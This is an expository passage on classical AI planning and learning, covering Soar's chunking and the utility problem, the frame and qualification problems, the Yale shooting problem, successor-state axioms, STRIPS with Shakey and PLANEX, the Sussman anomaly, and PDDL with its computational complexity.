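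A larger test on 15 typical orders supports this reading. Without learning, an extended version of R1-Soar needed 1,583 decisions. Learning reduced this by 14% on the first pass, mostly through reuse of rules within each order. Rules learned on one order had little effect on others, and some were too general and sent the search in the wrong direction. After two passes with learning on, the total for the same 15 orders fell to 261. The test shows that Soar can turn slow search into fast recall, but it is much weaker evidence that Soar becomes good at configuring computers it hasn't seen.

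Transfer was better in the eight puzzle. Soar examined 20 states to solve one problem without learning, and 16 after learning from a problem with a different start and goal.

The way the user describes the states strongly affects how far a chunk transfers. Newell and colleagues demonstrated this with *macro-operators*, fixed sequences of moves like those people memorise for a Rubik's cube. In a sliding-tile puzzle, they had Soar put the blank in place first, then the blank and one tile, then the blank and two tiles, and so on. Soar worked out 35 sequences that together solve the puzzle from any solvable start.

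Storing each sequence separately would have taken 170 rules. Soar needed 112, because some rules served several sequences. When the researchers changed the description to record the tiles' positions relative to one another, Soar needed only 61, because a rule learned in one corner now also worked in the others. Soar found the sequences by itself, but people had chosen the order of the subgoals and the description that made the rules general.

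### When learned rules slow the search

Decision counts leave out how long each decision takes. Soar has to compare its rules with working memory at every step, so each new rule can add to the cost of every later decision, including the many to which it doesn't apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated the condition that a learned rule has to meet: its total benefits must exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. They were working on PRODIGY, another problem solver that learned from its own searches. Minton called this the *utility problem*. Roughly,

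utility = (time saved per use × frequency of use) − cost of checking

Suppose a rule saves 100 milliseconds whenever it applies, but applies at only one step in 50. It saves an average of two milliseconds per step. If checking whether it applies takes three milliseconds per step, the program would run faster without the rule, even though the rule is correct.

In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured this effect in Soar. They counted actions, which are the additions that rules make to working memory, and timed the matching before and after learning.

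| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Increase in time per action | Total matching time (before learning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 4.0 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 3.1 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 17 times | 1.2 |
| Eight puzzle | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 1.0 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 0.20 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 0.19 |
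| Water jug | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 0.19 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

Learning reduced the number of actions in every task, but in the magic square task, learning just five rules made matching take four times as long. Among several dozen tasks in the project's history, the researchers found only four such cases, the first four in the table, but users still could not count on learning to make Soar faster.

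The grid task shows how matching a learned chunk can take more work than solving the original problem. Soar has to find a path between two points on a grid, where each point has four neighbours. If the path has four steps, Soar considers four neighbours at each step and makes 16 partial matches. The chunk it learns has a very general condition, which is that some path of four steps leads from the current point to the destination. To check that condition, Soar follows every path of four steps, which takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches.

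Good advice may have led the original search straight to the destination, but chunking leaves that advice out of the learned rule's conditions. Matching the rule therefore involves a blind search, which Soar can't guide with heuristics because matching is a fixed process that always finds every match. In the worst case, matching a chunk is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT.

### Remedies for expensive rules

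To remedy this, Tambe and colleagues restricted how users describe a task by allowing each attribute only one value. In the original description of the grid, a point has a single attribute, "connected", with four values. Under the restriction, it has separate attributes for its neighbours above, below, left and right. The chunk then describes one particular path, such as up, right, up, right, and checking it takes four partial matches. In general, the work of checking a chunk now grows only in proportion to the number of its conditions.

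Each narrower chunk covers less, so 25 of them are needed to replace the general one in the grid. Together they take 100 partial matches, compared with 340 for the general chunk, and the advantage grows quickly as paths get longer. For paths of ten steps, the general chunk would need about 1.4 million partial matches, and the narrower ones 1,210 in total.

The restriction worked well in the tasks where learning had caused problems. In the eight puzzle, learning had increased the total running time from 28.7 to 34.6 seconds. With the new description, it reduced the time from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds, though Soar had to learn 86 rules instead of 11. The researchers chose the extra practice problems by hand to cover the missing cases, so the figures don't show how long Soar would take to learn those rules by itself. The restriction doesn't help when each destination has only one path to it, as in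 a branching tree, because there are no redundant paths to eliminate, and covering all the destinations can take exponentially many narrow rules.

PRODIGY instead kept only rules that seemed to save more time than they took to check. It used training problems to estimate how much time a rule would save, how often it would be used and how long it would take to check. It also simplified the rules' conditions to make them faster to check. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, found its estimates too crude, partly because it drew some of them from a single example. The value of a rule also depends on which other rules the program already has. Gratch and DeJong's system adopted a rule only when it was highly likely to improve performance.

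Tambe and colleagues rejected this kind of filter for Soar. Soar can't inspect its own rules, so the filter would have to be part of the fixed code, where later learning couldn't correct its mistakes. But neither approach makes learning useful for every problem. Etzioni (1990) argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that PRODIGY's learning depended on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same reasoning on smaller versions of a problem. Whether such explanations exist depends on the structure of the problem space.

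A large number of rules is not necessarily a problem. Laird and Rosenbloom report that a later system, Dispatcher-Soar, learned more than 10,000 rules, and that in some applications matching did not slow down even with tens of thousands. The trouble in the grid came from one rule that took a lot of computation to check.

### What the user still writes

Soar could improve its search within a problem space, but in 1987 it needed a person's help to take on a new task or devise a new way to represent one. Users wrote production rules for each task by hand. TAQL, a language Gregg Yost developed with Newell, later let users describe problem spaces and operators directly. With it, Yost built expert systems in Soar at least as fast as other developers did with tools made for particular domains.

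For the eight puzzle, the user's description consists of seven rules. Four select the problem space, set up the start and the goal, and recognise success. Another proposes the possible moves. These rules work for any start and goal. The last two carry out a move. One swaps the tile and the blank, and the other copies the positions of the remaining tiles.

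## Describing what actions change: the frame and qualification problems

Without the rule that copies the positions of the remaining tiles, obvious as it seems, the description would not specify where those tiles are after a move. The eight puzzle needs only one such rule because it has one kind of action and one kind of fact. With many kinds of each, stating what every action leaves unchanged can take far more work than stating what it changes. Researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to describe actions in logic.

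### Reading a plan off a proof

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the *situation calculus*, a way to describe change in first-order logic. A *situation* is the complete state of the world at one instant. Nobody can write down a complete state, so the user states only some facts about it. A *fluent* is anything that can differ between situations, such as at(robot, A, *s*), which is true if the robot is in room A in situation *s*. The term result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. Nested terms represent a plan, so result(*a*₂, result(*a*₁, *s*₀)) is the situation after doing *a*₁ and then *a*₂, starting from *s*₀.

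Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, used this kind of description to turn a theorem prover into a planner. The user asks whether there is a situation in which the goal holds, and the plan comes out of the proof. One of Green's examples has three axioms about an object, say a box:

1. The box is at *b* in situation *s*₁.
2. If the box is at *b*, pushing it from *b* to *c* leads to a situation where it is at *c*.
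3. If the box is at *c*, pushing it from *c* to *d* leads to a situation where it is at *d*.

The question is whether the box is at *d* in some situation. Green's program, QA3, assumed the opposite, that the box is never at *d*, and used an inference rule called resolution to look for a contradiction. By axiom 3, the box is then never at *c* either, since a push would take it to *d*. By axiom 2, it is also never at *b*, which contradicts axiom 1.

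Along the way, QA3 records what the unknown situation would have to be. Each of these steps fills in one action, working back from the last, until the record is result(push from *c* to *d*, result(push from *b* to *c*, *s*₁)). The robot performs the innermost action first. The user can set a different goal by changing one formula.

QA3 also solved the monkey and bananas problem and wrote a small program to sort two numbers. But its success depended heavily on how people wrote the axioms. Several users tried to describe the Tower of Hanoi, and many of their versions led to no solution. With a good set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disk puzzle easily, keeping only 25 of the 98 formulas it generated.

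One improvement was to require legal stacks of disks before each move as well as after it. The plans were correct either way, but the extra condition stopped the prover from exploring illegal positions as it searched backward from the goal. So the axioms guided the search as well as describing the puzzle.

### What the axioms leave open

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has two *effect axioms*, which describe what actions change:

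- After paint(*x*, *c*), the colour of *x* is *c*.
- After move(*x*, *p*), the position of *x* is *p*.

Suppose a red box is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A prover can deduce that the box ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue. It can't even deduce that the box was still in the house after the painting.

The problem lies in the axioms, not the prover. A conclusion follows from a set of axioms only if it is true in every world they allow, and these axioms allow worlds in which moving a box turns it green or painting it sends it to the attic. Brachman and Levesque (2003) point out more generally that if no effect axiom for an action mentions a fluent, we know nothing about that fluent after the action.

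McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem when they tried to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up someone's number and dialling it. The proof failed because their axioms did not imply that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home.

The obvious repair is to add *frame axioms* ("frame" is short for "frame of reference"), which describe what actions do not change. Painting an object does not change its position, and moving it does not change its colour, so these two actions and two fluents need two extra axioms. With 100 actions and 50 fluents, there are 5,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 200 pairs need effect axioms and the other 4,800 need frame axioms. Every new action that changes two fluents adds 48 more frame axioms.

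The axioms take work to apply as well as to write. Suppose the last step of a ten-step plan depends on 20 facts that were true at the start and that none of the earlier steps affects. The prover needs 180 inferences to carry those facts through nine steps, just to establish that they are still true. It may have to do similar work for candidate plans that fail. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, listed this as a major disadvantage of Green's approach, along with its sensitivity to how people encoded the problem.

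### Frame, ramification and qualification

In the foreword to *Readings in Planning*, edited by Allen, Hendler and Tate, Nils Nilsson names three problems that people uncovered by trying to build planning systems. McCarthy's example of a trip to the airport can illustrate all three.

- **The frame problem** is how to represent what stays the same without listing it all. After the drive, the desk is still at home.
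- **The ramification problem** is how to represent indirect effects. If a suitcase was in the boot of the car, it is now at the airport too, although the action was only to drive the car.
- **The qualification problem** is that the conditions for an action to work have no natural end. The car needs fuel and a charged battery, and there must not be a potato in the tailpipe. Whoever writes the conditions can always think of another.

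If frame axioms are missing, the solver can't prove that a good plan works. If a qualification is missing, it can prove that the car will reach the airport even when the car won't start. If a ramification is missing, its description of the world after the action is false or incomplete.

The problems also interfere with each other. The frame axiom "driving a car does not move suitcases" is false if there is a suitcase in the boot. Green's robot had a single frame axiom for all pushable objects, which was that when the robot pushes one object, every other object stays where it is. Green pointed out that this axiom fails whenever the pushed object bumps into something else.

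### Assuming normality

People seem to assume that things stay as they are unless they have a reason to think otherwise, rather than reasoning with thousands of frame axioms. This is an example of *default reasoning*, in which a conclusion has to be withdrawn when new information contradicts it. Ordinary logic can't express this because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding an axiom never removes a conclusion.

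Around 1980, several researchers developed *nonmonotonic* logics to allow for this. In Reiter's default logic, a rule has the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, then believe C". Under McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, a chosen predicate is true of as few things as the axioms permit.

To apply circumscription to the frame problem, McCarthy introduced a predicate for abnormality. AB(*f*, *a*, *s*) means that something about doing action *a* in situation *s* stops fact *f* from being true. One axiom then covers persistence:

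```
holds(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))
```

If a fact is true and the action is not abnormal with respect to it, the fact stays true afterwards. The user lists the abnormal cases, such as painting, which is abnormal with respect to colour, and circumscription rules out any others. In the example with 100 actions, this single axiom replaces all 4,800 frame axioms, and the user only has to describe the 200 changes.

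The same device partly solves the qualification problem. A user can write that a car normally starts, and add the potato later as an exception without rewriting the rule.

More precisely, circumscription keeps only the *minimal models*. A model is a way the world could be that satisfies the axioms. It is minimal if removing one or more of its abnormalities, and changing nothing else, would always violate the axioms. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model, so when minimal models disagree, the conclusions can be very weak.

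### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, tested whether this gave the answers people intended. In Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, and in a revised article, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), they asked what happens when someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. The axioms are simple:

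1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive, and the person is dead afterwards.
4. Facts persist unless something is abnormal (the axiom above).

No axiom describes any effect of waiting, so the gun should still be loaded when the shot comes, and the person should die. But there are two minimal models:

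| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun **not** loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | Shooting, with respect to being alive | Waiting, with respect to the gun's being loaded |

The intended model comes from making assumptions in the order of events. Nothing forces loading to be abnormal, so the person is still alive. Nothing forces waiting to be abnormal, so the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then makes the shooting abnormal, and the person dies.

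We get the other model by starting at the end and assuming that the shooting is *not* abnormal, so the person survives. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so the wait must have been abnormal, with the gun becoming unloaded for no apparent reason.

Each model has one abnormality, and neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's, so circumscription does not favor either model. It therefore implies only that the person is alive or dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, so the details of circumscription are probably not the cause.

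One response was to build in the order of time. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the intended model. Vladimir Lifschitz modified circumscription so that users could specify a similar preference. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference now determined the answer, so users had to know the right answer first and then find an axiom that produced it.

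The preference for changes that happen as late as possible isn't always right either. Suppose a person parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Friday. The preference implies that the car was stolen just before the owner returned, but there is no reason to believe that.

### Successor-state axioms

Another approach is to list everything that could cause each kind of change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits Andrew Haas (1987) with axioms of this type. For example, if a robot is holding an object in one situation but not in the next, it must have put the object down. If the robot did anything else, ordinary logic implies that it is still holding the object, so no default reasoning is needed.

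In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave a systematic way to obtain such axioms. For each fluent *F*, the user collects the effect axioms into two conditions. P*ꜰ*(*a*, *s*) covers all the ways an action can make *F* true, and N*ꜰ*(*a*, *s*) covers all the ways it can make *F* false. If those lists are complete, *F* obeys a *successor-state axiom*:

```
F(result(a, s)) ↔ P_F(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N_F(a, s))
```

So *F* is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. Brachman and Levesque (2005) use the example of whether an object is broken. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and repairing an object mends it. The resulting axiom is:

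```
Broken(x, result(a, s)) ↔
      (a drops x ∧ Fragile(x))
    ∨ (a explodes a bomb that is next to x in s)
    ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬(a repairs x))
```

Painting is not on the list, so a vase that was intact before someone painted it is intact afterwards, and the user does not have to write an axiom about painting and vases.

With 50 fluents, there are 50 successor-state axioms instead of 4,800 frame axioms. They are longer, since the 200 changes have to go somewhere, but that is an average of only four per axiom. The total length grows with the number of effects, not with the number of actions times the number of fluents. (The user also needs to state the conditions for each action, and that different names stand for different actions. Written out in pairs, 100 actions would need 4,950 such statements, so it is better to build this rule into the solver.)

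This approach also gives the intended answer to the Yale shooting problem:

```
Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)
Alive(result(a, s))  ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))
```

The first axiom implies that the gun is still loaded after the wait, and the second implies that the person dies. The user specifies what can unload the gun (here, nothing) before the solver infers what happened, so the solver can't add a cause that unloads it and conclude that the person survives.

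Successor-state axioms also let the engine replace a question about the situation after an action with one about the situation before it, and repeat this until it reaches the initial situation. The engine still has to carry unchanged facts through every step, unless it stores them in a way that lets it leave them untouched.

The subtitle of Reiter's paper calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)", and the "sometimes" matters. The method relies on these assumptions:

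- The user has listed every way in which an action can change each fluent.
- Each action has a definite result.
- Actions happen one at a time, and nothing else changes the world.
- There are no indirect effects, or the user has already worked them into the axioms. The axiom for a suitcase's position has to mention driving the car that contains it.

Researchers have since extended these formalisms to some harder cases, including simultaneous actions, uncertain results and continuous change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, which seems fair if the user can supply a complete list of effects. The qualification problem is further from being solved. A solver can assume that the listed exceptions are the only ones and so make a plan, but this doesn't help it discover unlisted exceptions, such as a potato in a car's tailpipe.

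### Knowing what is relevant

Philosophers interpreted the frame problem much more broadly. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider after an action.

When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it has to update its belief about the cup's position, but not its beliefs about the room temperature or the date. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon's position has changed as well. A robot with a few hundred beliefs could check them all every time it moved its arm, but a robot with as many beliefs as a person has could hardly do so.

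An engineer's answer is what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to change the facts that the action is known to affect and leave the rest alone. Fodor replied that somebody must already have worked out which facts the action affects, and this is the hard part, because in principle anything could be relevant to anything else. Hubert Dreyfus added that relevance depends on the context. Taking out a cup matters differently to a robot making tea than to a robot cleaning the cupboard. If the robot needs rules to recognise the context, it needs to know which features are relevant to recognising it, and so on without end.

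Defenders of the classical approach reply that a reasoner does not have to be perfect, since people overlook consequences too, as beginners at chess do. They add that the regress of contexts may stop somewhere, and that building a useful warehouse planner doesn't require explaining human common sense. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) considers the philosophical objections only superficially related to the original problem.

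The two problems are different, so solving the technical one doesn't answer Fodor. Pointing out that people are fallible doesn't quite answer him either, because people who consider only some of their beliefs still choose reasonably good ones, and the question is how they do it. But his argument has little force against a solver that works with 50 fluents and 100 actions, because whoever chose them has already decided what is relevant.

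An example from Fodor shows how much the choice of vocabulary matters. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning on the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. An axiom for this is easy to write, so it isn't a problem for the logic. But most actions leave most facts unchanged only if the vocabulary is sensible, and the person who writes the specification has to supply that vocabulary.

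### Correct plans for the wrong world

A sound planner's plans are guaranteed to work only in the world that the specification describes. Suppose the delivery robot can reach room G by a ramp in two moves or by a corridor in four, but the ramp is too steep for the robot when it is carrying a parcel. If the specification omits this restriction, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose the ramp even when the robot has a parcel. Its reasoning is correct, because the ramp is the shortest route in the building as specified.

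Omissions like this one do disproportionate damage because an action with a missing cost or condition looks better than it is, so the planner tends to choose it over fully described actions. Other omissions make the planner miss good plans, such as a route through a door that nobody listed.

More detail makes the search harder, so adding it is not always the best solution. Green deliberately accepted inaccurate axioms for pushing objects, because simple axioms led to shorter proofs. After each push, the robot was to check where the object had ended up and make a new plan if necessary. This works well if the object has slipped a little to one side, because the robot can push it again. But if the description covers only where objects are, the robot would find a broken vase in the correct position and move on to the next step.

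## STRIPS and PDDL: the input languages of planners

Green's work on QA3 was partly meant for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who worked on the same robot, stopped trying to describe actions in logic because the frame problem caused so much trouble. Their planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), describes each situation in logic but treats an action as an instruction for editing that description. Most planners' input languages still work this way.

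### Search between models, proof within them

A *world model* in STRIPS is a set of first-order formulas describing one situation. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program was finished, points out that Green's prover combined two kinds of search, one for actions leading from one situation to another and one for inferences about a single situation, such as whether the robot was next to a box. Doing both with one prover was very inefficient, so Nilsson and Fikes separated them. The finished program, described in *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), uses a theorem prover only to find out what follows from one world model. It gets from one model to the next by means-ends analysis, as GPS did.

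The user describes each action in three parts:

- The **precondition** is a formula that must follow from the current model.
- The **delete list** names what may no longer be true after the action.
- The **add list** names what the action makes true.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a small example. A robot is in room R1, box 1 is in room R2, and door D1 connects the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1.

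1. The prover fails to prove the goal from the initial model. It could continue if the model contained "box 1 is in R1".
2. STRIPS looks through the add lists for an action that adds this fact, and finds pushing a box through a door. The precondition becomes a subgoal: the robot and the box must be in the same room, with a door from there to R1.
3. The prover can't prove the subgoal either, because the robot is not in R2. Going through a door would put it there, and the precondition for that follows from the initial model. STRIPS applies the action, which produces a new model.
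4. In the new model, the precondition for pushing holds. STRIPS applies that action too, and the goal now follows.

The unfinished proof corresponds to the "difference" in GPS. In GPS, a person had to write a table connecting differences to operators, but STRIPS gets the same information from the add lists, which are already part of the action descriptions. This guidance is only a heuristic, because STRIPS ignores the delete lists at this point and may choose an action that deletes another fact the proof needs.

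Fikes and Nilsson tested STRIPS on three goals, using the same seven kinds of action and the same starting situation for each, a corridor with four rooms.

| Goal | Actions in the plan | Nodes in the search tree | Total seconds | Seconds spent on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light switch | 6 | 21 | 113 | 83 |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 9 | 66 | 50 |
| Go to a place in another room | 5 | 12 | 123 | 105 |

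STRIPS did little searching and spent most of its time on proofs. Its plans weren't always good. To reach the light switch, one plan had the robot climb onto a box, climb off again, push the box to the switch and climb back on.

### The update rule and its limits

Later planners mostly did without the theorem prover by simplifying the world model. A state became a plain set of facts, such as "parcel 1 is in room C", and any fact not in the set counted as false. A planner can then check a precondition by looking it up. If pre(*a*), del(*a*) and add(*a*) are the precondition, delete list and add list of action *a*, the rule for applying it in state *s* is:

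```
if pre(a) ⊆ s, the next state is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
```

If the state contains every fact in an action's precondition, the planner can apply the action by removing the facts it deletes and then inserting the facts it adds. When the delivery robot moves from room A to room C, the planner removes "the robot is in A" and adds "the robot is in C". Parcel 1 stays where it was because the move doesn't delete the fact that records its location.

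STRIPS avoids the frame problem by assuming that an action changes only what its lists mention, so it needs no frame axioms. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson called their original version of this solution "vague and flawed". One difficulty was that a world model could contain formulas derived from other formulas. For example, the model might include "box 1 is next to box 2", which must be deleted when either box moves. STRIPS therefore had to record which basic facts each derived formula depended on. It had no precise semantics until Vladimir Lifschitz worked one out in the 1980s.

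The basic rule also leaves out a good deal. Like Reiter's axioms, it covers only single actions with definite results in a world that nothing else changes. It also treats actions as instantaneous, and their effects can't depend on the state. If pushing a trolley also moves whatever is on it, the user needs a separate action for each possible load, and ten parcels that may or may not be on the trolley make 1,024 loads. (Later languages allow conditional effects, which solve this particular problem.)

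### Shakey and PLANEX

The robot was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. The camera shook so much when the cart moved that people called the robot Shakey. By 1972 it was working in seven rooms with eight doors and several boxes, which STRIPS described with about 160 axioms.

Shakey's actions often had results that STRIPS had not predicted. A program called PLANEX monitored the plan and decided what to do next. Comparing the whole world with the predicted state would have been no use, because the two hardly ever matched exactly and most of the differences didn't matter. PLANEX instead used the facts that the *rest* of the plan depended on, which Fikes and colleagues called a *kernel*. A kernel contains the goal and the preconditions of the remaining actions, except for anything those actions will themselves bring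 about. The plan for fetching the box has three:

| Point in the plan | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Before going through the door | Robot in R1, box in R2, D1 connects R1 and R2 |
| Before pushing the box | Robot in R2, box in R2, D1 connects R1 and R2 |
| End | Box in R1 |

After every action, PLANEX checked the kernels from last to first and continued from the latest one that was true. If Shakey got stuck and was still in R1, it would try the door again. If someone had already moved the box to R1, Shakey would stop. If someone had moved the box to a room with no door to R1, no kernel would be true, and STRIPS would make a new plan.

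PLANEX also stored plans with variables in place of particular doors and rooms. If a plan led through a second room to a third and the door between them was locked, PLANEX could sometimes reuse the plan to go through a fourth room instead. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) describes a film in which Charley Rosen, the founder of SRI's AI laboratory, moves the boxes while Shakey is working, and PLANEX recovers from the change.

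This took little computation and was an effective way to cope with an imperfect model. It could also correct some of STRIPS's mistakes. In the light-switch plan, for example, everything needed for pushing the box is already true before the robot climbs onto it, so PLANEX would skip the detour. But PLANEX relied on the sensor readings being correct, and it could check only facts expressible in the model's vocabulary.

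### The Sussman anomaly

STRIPS was weak at handling several goals at once. Like other early planners, it achieved them one after another and then checked whether they were all still true. The Sussman anomaly, a problem with three blocks, shows what can go wrong. It is named after Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the early 1970s with his program HACKER. The robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The goals are to have block A on block B and block B on block C.

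```
Start          Goal

                A
C               B
A   B           C
```

If the planner works first on the goal of having A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. To achieve the other goal it then has to move B, but A is on top of B, so it takes A off and undoes the first goal.

Putting B on C first is worse. This takes one move, but it leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three. To free A, the planner has to take B off C.

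A planner can recover by achieving the lost goal again, which takes five moves in all if it starts with A on B and seven if it starts with B on C. The shortest plan takes three steps: move C to the table, put B on C, put A on B. To produce it, the planner has to start on the goal of A on B, interrupt that to put B on C, and then finish. No plan that completes one goal before starting the other is this short.

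*Partial-order planning* leaves the order of the actions open until there is a reason to fix it. The first planner to work this way was NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti published in 1975. For the three blocks, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The goals require two actions, "put A on B" and "put B on C", in no particular order.
2. C is on A, so the plan also needs "move C to the table", and this must come before "put A on B".
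3. Once A is on B, the robot can't move B. So "put B on C" must come before "put A on B".
4. Once B is on C, the robot can't move C. So "move C to the table" must come before "put B on C".

The three-move plan is the only order that satisfies all these constraints. The planner found it by looking for ways one action could interfere with another, without having to choose which goal to finish first.

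NOAH did not backtrack, so it could miss solutions. Austin Tate's NONLIN could return to untried alternatives. A more basic drawback is that a partly ordered plan has no single state at each point, since what is true depends on which actions have happened. Hendler and colleagues note that just checking whether a precondition holds can take exponential time.

The anomaly is a fault in the search method, not in the STRIPS description of the blocks. A planner that tries every possible move from every state finds the three-move plan easily because it never commits to finishing one goal before another. On larger problems, such a planner needs some other guidance.

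### One domain file, many problem files

For a long time, each planner had its own version of the STRIPS language, which made planners hard to compare. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced the *Planning Domain Definition Language*, or PDDL, for the first international planning competition, and it became the standard. A PDDL specification has two files. The *domain file* describes the types of object, the possible facts and the actions. The *problem file* lists the objects in one problem, the facts true at the start, and the goal.

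This is a domain file for the delivery robot, which can carry one parcel at a time:

```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room parcel)
  (:predicates (next-to ?x ?y - room) (robot-in ?x - room)
               (in ?p - parcel ?x - room)
               (carrying ?p - parcel) (hand-empty))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?x ?y - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-in ?x) (next-to ?x ?y))
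    :effect (and (not (robot-in ?x)) (robot-in ?y)))
  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?x - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-in ?x) (in ?p ?x) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (not (in ?p ?x)) (not (hand-empty))
                 (carrying ?p)))
  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?x - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-in ?x) (carrying ?p))
    :effect (and (not (carrying ?p)) (in ?p ?x) (hand-empty))))
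```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. Effects that begin with "not" form the delete list, and the others form the add list. Here is a problem file with the goal of having parcel 1 in room G:

```
(define (problem parcels)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects a c g - room  p1 p2 p3 - parcel)
  (:init (robot-in a) (hand-empty)
         (next-to a c) (next-to c a) (next-to c g) (next-to g c)
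         (in p1 c) (in p2 g) (in p3 g))
  (:goal (in p1 g)))
```

And here is one with the goal of having all three parcels in room A:

```
(define (problem parcels)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects a c g - room  p1 p2 p3 - parcel)
  (:init (robot-in a) (hand-empty)
         (next-to a c) (next-to c a) (next-to c g) (next-to g c)
         (in p1 c) (in p2 g) (in p3 g))
  (:goal (and (in p1 a) (in p2 a) (in p3 a))))
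```

Only the last line differs. The shortest plan for parcel 1 has four actions: move to C, pick up the parcel, move to G and put it down. The shortest plan for all three has 16, because the robot has to make three trips. Neither file contains advice on how to find these plans.

### Grounding

Most planners begin by replacing the variables with actual objects in every possible way, which is called *grounding*. With three rooms and three parcels, "move", "pick-up" and "put-down" each have 3 × 3 = 9 instances, or 27 in total. No action changes which rooms are next to each other, so only four of the nine moves can ever happen, and the planner can discard the other five.

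The number of instances grows quickly with the number of variables in an action. With 100 rooms and 1,000 parcels, there are 10,000 instances of "move" and 100,000 each of the other two, or 210,000 in total. A single action that replaced all three, "take parcel *p* from room *x* to room *y*", would have 1,000 × 100 × 100 = 10 million instances. Adding a choice of 50 trolleys would raise that to 500 million, too many for most planners to list. Splitting an action into smaller ones can therefore let a planner start on a problem that would otherwise be too large, although it also makes the plans longer.

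### How hard planning can be

After grounding, a problem has a fixed number of facts, each true or false. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

Part of the proof shows that a limited amount of memory is enough. With *n* facts, there are at most 2ⁿ states, so a shortest plan never has more than 2ⁿ − 1 actions. To check whether one state can be reached from another in that many steps, a program can try every state as the halfway point and check each half in the same way, reusing the memory from the first half for the second. The halving goes about *n* levels deep, and each level stores only a few states of *n* bits each, so the program needs roughly *n*² bits of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time.

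The other part is to show that planning is at least as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The facts can represent the contents of a computer's memory, and each action can carry out one step of a computation. A plan then exists exactly when the computation ends with "yes".

Therefore, no planner can be fast on every problem unless all PSPACE problems have fast algorithms, which most researchers doubt. Some plans are also too long to write down. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with 60 disks can be described in a few lines, but its shortest solution has more than 10¹⁸ moves.

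A particular domain can still be easy despite the theorem. If the rooms in a building are all connected, a simple program can fetch the parcels one by one, in time that grows modestly with the size of the problem. Any arrangement of blocks is easy to produce by putting every block on the table and building the towers from the bottom up, but Gupta and Nau showed that finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard. So a domain can be easy or hard depending on how good a plan the user wants. A general planner has the added difficulty that it isn't given the easy method.

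### PDDL written by language models

Writing PDDL takes expertise, so researchers have tried using language models to write it. The results depend heavily on which part of the specification the model has to write.

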